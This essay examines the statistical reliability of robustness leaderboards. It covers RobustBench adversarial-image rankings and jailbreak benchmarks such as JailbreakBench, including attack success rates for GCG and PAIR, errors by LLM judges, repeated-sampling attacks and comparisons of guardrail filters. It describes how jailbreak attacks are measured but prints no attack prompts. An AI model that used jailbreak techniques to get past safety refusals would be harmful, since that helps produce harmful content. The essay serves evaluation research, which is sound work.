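Testing every pair in a ranking separately produces false positives. The top 20 networks form 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally robust, an average of 9.5 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Only 19 pairs are neighbors in the ranking, but which pairs those are depends on the scores, so a safe correction has to cover all 190. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 190 and so raises the required difference from 1.96 standard errors to 3.65.

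Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, turn such comparisons into a confidence set for each rank. In their small example, they rank five areas of the United States by how far children from poor families rise in income. Trenton is third. One area is significantly better than Trenton, one is significantly worse, and the other two are too close to call. Trenton could therefore be second, third or fourth. In general,

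best possible rank = 1 + number of entries significantly better

worst possible rank = number of entries − number significantly worse

If there is at most a 5% chance of at least one mistake across all the comparisons, including putting a pair in the wrong order, there is at least a 95% chance that every set contains its defense's true rank.

The last two columns of the next table apply this to the top 20 networks and show the possible ranks of each among the 20. The calculation uses the Bonferroni correction and the same disagreement rate for every pair. "Extra" again marks networks trained on additional real images.

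| Rank | Network | Best known | Lead over next (images) | Possible ranks at 5% disagreement | Possible ranks at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson 2024, large | 73.71% | 61 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 2 | MeanSparse on Bartoldson 2024 | 73.10% | 151 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | Bartoldson 2024, small | 71.59% | 52 | 3–4 | 3–5 |
| 4 | Peng 2023 | 71.07% | 38 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| 5 | Wang 2023, large | 70.69% | 98 | 4–5 | 3–6 |
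| 6 | Bai 2024 | 69.71% | 77 | 6–7 | 5–7 |
| 7 | MeanSparse on Peng 2023 | 68.94% | 88 | 6–7 | 6–9 |
| 8 | Bai 2023 | 68.06% | 33 | 8–10 | 7–10 |
| 9 | Cui 2023 | 67.73% | 42 | 8–10 | 7–11 |
| 10 | Wang 2023, small | 67.31% | 75 | 8–11 | 8–12 |
| 11 | Rebuffi 2021, large, extra | 66.56% | 46 | 10–14 | 9–14 |
| 12 | Gowal 2021, large | 66.10% | 23 | 11–14 | 10–14 |
| 13 | Gowal 2020, large, extra | 65.87% | 8 | 11–14 | 11–14 |
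| 14 | Huang 2022 | 65.79% | 121 | 11–14 | 11–15 |
| 15 | Rebuffi 2021, largest | 64.58% | 38 | 15–18 | 14–20 |
| 16 | Kang 2021 | 64.20% | 0 | 15–18 | 15–20 |
| 17 | Rebuffi 2021, large | 64.20% | 31 | 15–18 | 15–20 |
| 18 | Xu 2023 | 63.89% | 51 | 15–20 | 15–20 |
| 19 | Gowal 2021, small | 63.38% | 3 | 18–20 | 15–20 |
| 20 | Pang 2022 | 63.35% | | 18–20 | 15–20 |

All 20 networks have more than one possible rank, even at 5% disagreement. At 12% disagreement, two networks must be 1.26 points apart to differ significantly, and only one of the 19 gaps between neighboring networks is that large. The broad order is much firmer, since 154 of the 190 pairs still differ significantly. Covering all 99 networks would mean comparing 4,851 pairs and would raise the required gap to about 1.5 points.

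Assuming the same disagreement rate for every pair of networks is rough, and it fits the first two rows badly. The second network is a modified copy of the first, so they probably disagree on far fewer images than unrelated networks do. Their 61-image gap would be significant after the correction if they disagreed on at most 279 images. Even a significant gap wouldn't show that both networks had faced equally strong attacks.

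Results for individual images would remove the need to assume a rate. Mogstad and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate the likely size of the largest error among all the differences. This accounts for the overlap between comparisons, so the sets can be smaller than with Bonferroni. They also describe a stepwise version that narrows the sets further. *csranks* (2024) presents a software package that computes these sets.

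A more obvious use of the bootstrap is to resample the images many times, rank the networks each time and report the range of ranks. Reports on the PISA school tests give ranges of this kind for countries, but Mogstad and colleagues show that the method fails when several entries are nearly equal. Suppose 11 networks are exactly tied. None is truly better than another, so first place in the group is a fair rank for each. But a network that scored sixth would land near the middle in most resamplings, and its range could exclude first place. With more tied entries, the chance that the range contains the true rank falls toward zero. The 11 networks at ranks 40 to 50 are close enough for this to matter.

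### Why the highest score is probably too high

Good luck with the test images helps a network reach first place, so the first-place score overstates that network's robust accuracy on average, even if every score in the table is unbiased by itself.

For two leading networks, the average amount of luck in the winner's score is

s × φ(δ/s)

where *s* is the standard error of their difference, δ is the true difference and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. At 12% disagreement, *s* is 0.35 points. If the two networks are equally robust, the winner's score is too high by 0.14 points on average. If the true difference is 0.61 points, like the present gap between first and second, the excess is only 0.03 points. With 20 equally robust networks, the best would exceed the average by 0.46 points, but the actual top 20 spread over ten points, so few of them compete for first place. Mogstad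 and colleagues note that their sets concern ranks and that Andrews and co-authors have developed separate methods for the value of the top-scoring entry.

Attack failures raise the top scores much more. A network on which AutoAttack works badly also rises in the table. On RobustBench, other attacks have lowered the AutoAttack score by more than two points for only four of the 99 CIFAR-10 networks, but three of those four had AutoAttack scores among the five highest. Part of the reason may be that researchers attack the leading networks more often, so similar errors lower in the table may have gone unnoticed.

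### Corrections larger than any interval

Those three networks, and a fourth on the CIFAR-100 table, are modified versions of other entries. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks and the CIFAR-100 one use MeanSparse, which is added to a trained network and removes small deviations of its internal features from their average. The other, Kang 2021, adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation.

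| Modified network | AutoAttack score | 95% interval | Best known score | Lead over original network, AutoAttack (points) | Lead over original network, best known (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson 2024, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 74.4% to 76.1% | 73.10% | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse on Peng 2023, CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 71.2% to 73.0% | 68.94% | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| MeanSparse on Wang 2023, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 43.8% to 45.8% | 42.25% | +2.11 | −0.41 |
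| Neural ODE on Rebuffi 2021, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 70.4% to 72.2% | 64.20% | +4.70 | −2.36 |

All four corrected scores are far below the intervals, and each gain became a loss. Without the corrections, two of the networks would rank first, one on each table.

A paired test would have made the mistaken conclusion look more certain. Under McNemar's test, the smallest of the four leads, 1.01 points, is significant if the two networks' results differ on at most about 2,650 of the 10,000 images. The results of a network and its modified copy almost certainly differ on fewer, so all four gains would have been significant.

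The MeanSparse corrections come from Auto-PGD with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which substitutes the gradient of a similar but smoother function where a component gives the attack no useful gradient. MeanSparse flattens small changes in the features, so an ordinary gradient attack probably gets too little information about which way to move. For the neural ODE network, the evaluators made adversarial examples on the Rebuffi network it derives from, tried them on the neural ODE network, and combined the successes with AutoAttack's.

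It is more certain that the positive leads disappeared than that the leads in the last column are truly negative, because the original networks may not have been attacked as thoroughly. But BPDA adds little against an ordinary network, whose gradients are already usable, and AutoAttack already includes Auto-PGD. In the CIFAR-100 case, the original network did face one further attack, which lowered its score by 0.01 points.

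AutoAttack's automatic warning apparently flagged the neural ODE network but neither of the CIFAR-10 networks with MeanSparse. Talluri cites an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defenses, and doubts fixed test suites partly because new attacks reverse rankings. But that review covers only nine sources.

Software errors can also change the ranking. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues found that their test of ImageNet networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images was resizing and cropping images that were already the right size. Removing that step swapped the top two networks.

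### The case for the present practice

There is a reasonable case for leaderboards that omit confidence intervals. The maintainers run the same attack on every network themselves, so entrants can't raise their rank by choosing a weak attack. They test all networks in a table on the same images. Entrants have to share their trained networks, and anyone can download the public ones and attack them again. Robust accuracy has also risen over the years by much more than the sampling error.

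The strongest point in the leaderboard's defense is that its networks are public, so outside attacks can correct a score after publication, as they did for MeanSparse. Running the same attack on every network makes the comparison less even than it seems, because the attack can be much stronger on one network than on another. The column of best known accuracies corrects some of these cases but adds some unevenness of its own, as with Gowal's and Sehwag's networks.

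Using the same images for every network makes the comparison fair, but the ranking is also meant to hold for new images. Croce and colleagues measured robust accuracy on several variants of CIFAR-10, including newly collected photographs, and found a clear positive correlation with scores on the original test set. This supports the broad order, but their networks ranged from no robustness at all to the best available, so the correlation is weak evidence for the order of two networks half a percentage point apart.

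The long-term gains are real. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a front page from about late 2020, has a best CIFAR-10 score of 65.87%. The best score is now 7.84 points higher, a difference that would be significant at any disagreement rate. The individual steps vary a lot:

| New record | Best known score | Gain over previous record (points) | Significant if the two networks disagree on at most |
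|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi 2021 | 66.56% | 0.69 | 12.4% of images |
| Wang 2023 | 70.69% | 4.13 | any share |
| Peng 2023 | 71.07% | 0.38 | 3.75% of images |
| Bartoldson 2024 | 73.71% | 2.64 | any share |

Without knowing how often the networks disagree, we can be confident only in the second and fourth steps. Even those gains can't be credited to a single idea. The 2020 record holder trained on additional real images, Wang 2023 on 50 million synthetic images, and Bartoldson 2024 on 300 million synthetic images with a larger network. The leaderboard lists these differences beside the scores, but one ranking can't separate their effects. The leaderboard is therefore reliable for progress over several years and for gaps of a few points, but not for most neighboring ranks.

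### What a leaderboard could publish instead

The most useful addition would be a file that records, for each network and test image, whether the network withstood the attack. At one bit per result, the file would take about 124 kilobytes for all 99 networks and 10,000 images. Anyone could then count the discordant images for any pair of networks, compute rank sets without assuming a disagreement rate, and compare a new defense with published ones on the same subset of images.

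AutoAttack already produces these results, so for new entries the maintainers would only have to save them. Older entries might need another run. A run took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor for the medium-sized network in the four-seed test, so repeating it for 20 networks would take at least ten days, and longer for the largest ones. This would be mostly a one-time job, since the April 2026 table has no entry from a venue later than 2024, and when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked the repository in September 2025, it had last changed in March. Croce and colleagues have already set a precedent by publishing the scores on corrupted images separately for each type and severity of corruption.

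Results for individual images would also make the best known scores more accurate. At present, if one attack leaves 7,000 of 10,000 test images unbroken and another leaves 6,990, the table lists 69.90%. But two attacks rarely break exactly the same images. If the first attack broke 100 of the 6,990 images that the second left unbroken, the network's robust accuracy is at most 68.90%. The file should keep the worst result for each image across all attacks, along with the attack that produced it.

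The table could give each network's lead over the next one, with its paired interval, beside the score. For Peng 2023, at 12% disagreement, the lead would be 0.38 points with an interval from −0.30 to 1.06. The interval includes zero, so readers would see that the order of ranks 4 and 5 is uncertain. A column of possible ranks would show this uncertainty for the whole list, if it corrected for the number of comparisons.

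Giving statistically tied networks a shared rank is simpler than reporting a set of possible ranks for each, but the ties don't always form separate groups. At 12% disagreement, the data can't separate rank 7 from rank 9 or rank 9 from rank 11, but ranks 7 and 11 differ significantly. Putting ranks 7 and 11 in different groups would therefore split rank 9 from at least one network it is tied with. Sets of possible ranks avoid this problem because they can overlap. Shared ranks are still the right choice for exact ties.

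None of these intervals accounts for the error from a weak attack, so the table also needs a record of the attacks run on each network. It could list those that researchers have tried beyond AutoAttack, including the unsuccessful ones, with their dates and budgets. This would help readers interpret a best known score that equals the AutoAttack score, which is stronger evidence of robustness if five other attacks failed to lower it than if nobody tried another. When a stronger attack lowers a leading score, the maintainers could run it on the neighboring networks before changing the order.

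Training several networks per method is the addition that takes the most compute. For small networks, the leaderboard could ask for three or more and rank the method by their average score. The largest networks take too much compute to train repeatedly, but a column listing the number of training runs behind each score would require no extra training.

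## How much can a jailbreak benchmark of 100 prompts resolve?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Jailbreak benchmarks resemble the image benchmarks. Researchers run an attack on a fixed list of harmful prompts and report the attack success rate, the share of prompts for which the model gave a harmful answer. This rate corresponds to one minus robust accuracy, so a rate of 30% means the model withstood the attack on 70% of the prompts.

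*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 prompts, ten in each of ten categories such as fraud and malware. Five of its creators also worked on RobustBench, and its leaderboard reuses RobustBench's code, but the benchmark has a hundredth as many test items as CIFAR-10. On their conference checklist, Chao and colleagues answered "No" when asked whether they reported error bars.

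With 100 prompts, the 95% interval around a success rate of 50% extends about 10 points either way. For 5 successes, the Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If the attack never succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That is the one-sided 95% limit, the value of *p* at which 100 prompts would produce no success in only 5% of draws:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 2.95%

Comparisons between two attacks are just as coarse. McNemar's test needs at least six prompts on which only one attack succeeds, so no gap under 6 points can be significant at the 5% level. If the attacks' results differ on 20% of prompts, 100 prompts can reliably detect only differences of about 12.5 points, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 630 prompts. On Vicuna, an open model, the GCG attack succeeded on 80% of the prompts and PAIR on 69%. That 11-point lead is significant under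 the exact test only if their results differ on at most 25 prompts. Rates for single categories are very imprecise, since 5 successes in 10 prompts give a 95% interval from 24% to 76%.

### The choice of prompts

JailbreakBench limits random variation by having each model always pick the most likely next token. Chao and colleagues report that the remaining randomness is usually negligible on a local computer. Running the same model through a cloud service can shift the attack success rate by up to 1 to 3 percentage points. That is less than the 5-point standard error at a 50% success rate, but enough to obscure differences between rates near zero, such as GCG's 3% and PAIR's 0% on Llama-2. Commercial models can also change between tests. GCG's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after the benchmark's release, probably because of safety patches.

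The choice of prompts matters more. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of the 100 themselves, took 18 from an older list called AdvBench, and took 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. PAIR's results on Vicuna differed between these groups:

| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 32 | 58% | 45% to 70% |
| AdvBench | 18 | 15 | 83% | 61% to 94% |
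| HarmBench and competition | 27 | 22 | 81% | 63% to 92% |
| All | 100 | 69 | 69% | 59% to 77% |

A benchmark with only the AdvBench prompts would have given 83% instead of 69%. That 14-point difference is as large as the gap between two defenses that Chao and colleagues tested against the same attack, PAIR, on the same model. PAIR succeeded 55% of the time against SmoothLLM, which checks several slightly altered copies of each prompt, and 69% of the time against a filter for unusual text. Someone who compared one defense's result on the AdvBench prompts with another's on the full list could easily rank the two defenses wrongly.

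Chao and colleagues call the rates "relatively consistent" across sources and attribute the differences mainly to an uneven mix of categories. With only 18 AdvBench prompts, chance could explain much of the gap. But on all four models, the benchmark's strongest attack succeeded less often on the original prompts than on either of the other groups. An uneven mix would explain this pattern, but rates from different lists still wouldn't be comparable.

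Some lists also contain prompts that are barely harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a set of 160 prompts meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. They judged that answering only one of the ten prompts in the political activities category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

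### When the judge is wrong

Image benchmarks are scored by comparing the network's answer with a stored label, whereas scoring a jailbreak benchmark requires judging whether free-form text is harmful. An automatic judge, often another language model, usually does this. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses. They chose Llama-3-70B, which agreed with the experts on 90.7% of the responses. It wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless responses and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones.

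If each prompt gets one response and a share α of the responses are truly harmful, the expected success rate with this judge is

0.945α + 0.116(1 − α)

A true rate of 20% would appear as 28% and a true rate of 50% as 53%, so the gap between two such models would shrink from 30 points to 25. The judge's error rate differs between models, so an evaluator can't recover the true rates just by reversing the formula. The same judge recorded no successes for PAIR on Llama-2, which would be practically impossible if it wrongly flagged 11.6% of that model's refusals.

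Two equally safe models can get different scores if the judge's error rates differ between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each system's responses are truly harmful and the judge labels 80% of them correctly, but it flags 46% of the first system's responses as harmful and 60% of the second's. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. For the second, those rates are 90% and 30%. More prompts would only make the false 14-point gap look more significant.

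Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test by Andriushchenko and co-authors in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect when they tested eight attacks on three models with 50 prompts each. One attack succeeded in 96.0% of the 150 cases according to a judge that looks only for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% according to a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. The attack ranked first with one judge and last with the other. Nguyen and colleagues read its 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 restated the request without answering it.

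Better judges also have trouble with responses to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic judges with human ratings of 6,642 responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than random guessing. The result doesn't apply to all responses, because people rated only those that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are probably easier to judge. But the flagged responses determine the success rate, and people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful.

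An attack on an ordinary image classifier can't understate its robust accuracy on the tested images, but a judge that mistakes a harmless response for a successful jailbreak can make a language model look less safe than it is. The measured jailbreak success rate can therefore be higher or lower than the true rate.

### One attempt or a hundred

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt once may comply the next time. Many benchmarks count a prompt as a success if any of *K* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, as with restarts. For *p* = 1%, this is 63% after 100 attempts.

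Extra restarts on an ordinary image classifier bring the score closer to one fixed value, the network's true robust accuracy. When a language model samples its answers randomly, the attack success rate measures a different risk for each number of attempts. The rate after one attempt measures the risk from a user who asks once, and the rate after 100 measures the risk from someone who keeps trying. Testing 100 prompts once each gives little information about the second risk, even if no attempt succeeds. The chance of success could still be 3% per attempt, and if every prompt had that chance, 100 attempts per prompt would succeed on about 95% of them.

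The success rate after one attempt doesn't determine the rate after many. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 prompts and never with the others, while a second complies with each prompt 20% of the time. Both have a single-attempt rate of 20%. After ten attempts, the first model's rate is still 20% and the second's is 89%.

Some published comparisons have given one attack more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and co-authors, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, but counted the best of 392 responses per prompt for its own method and only one for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 responses from a Llama 2 model to each of 160 unaltered prompts, and 83% of the prompts produced at least one success. In an earlier study with the same prompts and about 50 attempts per attack, the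 best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show why a new attack needs a baseline with the same number of attempts.

Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 100 harmless responses to the same prompt have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 unaltered prompts on Llama 2. With one attempt per prompt, the judge that looks for refusal phrases and the language-model judge both gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 attempts per prompt, the refusal-phrase judge gave 100% and the language-model judge gave 50%, while the researchers' own informal reading of the responses gave about 42%.

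In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that benefited most from the judge's false alarms sampled up to 10,000 responses per prompt. In one comparison, its success rate was the highest of all the attacks, but it fell to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also found harmful. This correction is rough because a prompt with several flagged responses is more likely to have at least one that is truly harmful. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

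A significance test doesn't correct for unequal attempts. In another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack on Vicuna could generate up to 25 responses per prompt and a second attack only one. The first led by 64% to 32%. When both could generate at most five, the second led by 66% to 16%. Either lead would be significant on 50 prompts at any disagreement rate. The new limit also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance, partly because they didn't repeat the full experiment.

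Researchers can also tune an attack's settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues against reporting only the best setting's success rate. It proposes also reporting the gap between that rate and the average over all tested settings, and the share of prompts that at least one setting breaks. Choosing the best setting on the test prompts also inflates its score through luck. If ten settings are equally good and any two disagree on 10% of prompts, the best score on 100 prompts will exceed the average by about 3.4 points.

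### Ten safety filters on 1,445 prompts

Young's comparison of ten safety filters (guardrail models) shows what a larger test and a paired analysis can resolve. Its scores are accuracies rather than attack success rates, because 510 of the 1,445 prompts were harmless and a filter should allow them. Young used bootstrap intervals and McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction for the 45 pairs of filters. The last column gives the accuracy on 145 prompts that Young created for the study rather than taking from public collections.

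| Filter | Accuracy, all prompts | 95% interval | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 83.4% to 87.1% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 80.8% to 84.8% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% | 78.9% to 83.0% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% | 59.9% to 64.8% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7% | 58.2% to 63.3% | 24.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9% | 57.4% to 62.5% | 51.0% |
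| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5% | 52.9% to 58.0% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | 52.2% to 57.2% | 29.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4% | 45.9% to 51.0% | 24.8% |
| LlamaGuard-7B | 38.0% | 35.5% to 40.5% | not listed |

All nine differences between the top filter and the others remained significant after the correction, including its 2.5-point lead over WildGuard. A lead of that size could not have been significant on 100 prompts.

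Young gives no test results for the other 36 pairs, but many can be worked out from the accuracies. After the correction, a lead of 124 prompts, or 8.6 points, is significant however often the two filters disagree, so at least 23 of the 36 differences are significant too. The remaining 13 include the one between second and third place, where WildGuard leads by about 26 prompts. That lead is significant after the correction only if the two filters disagree on at most about 63 of the 1,445 prompts.

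On the new prompts, Qwen3Guard falls to fifth of the nine filters listed, 17 points behind LlamaGuard-3-1B. Even with only 145 prompts, that gap is significant at the 5% level however often the two filters disagree. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts or overfitted to their style, but can't prove either. The new prompts may also favor attack styles that Young expected to work. Nearly all the new prompts are harmful, while more than a third of the public ones are harmless. This difference explains little of Qwen3Guard's fall, because it classified about 90% of both the harmful and the harmless public prompts correctly.
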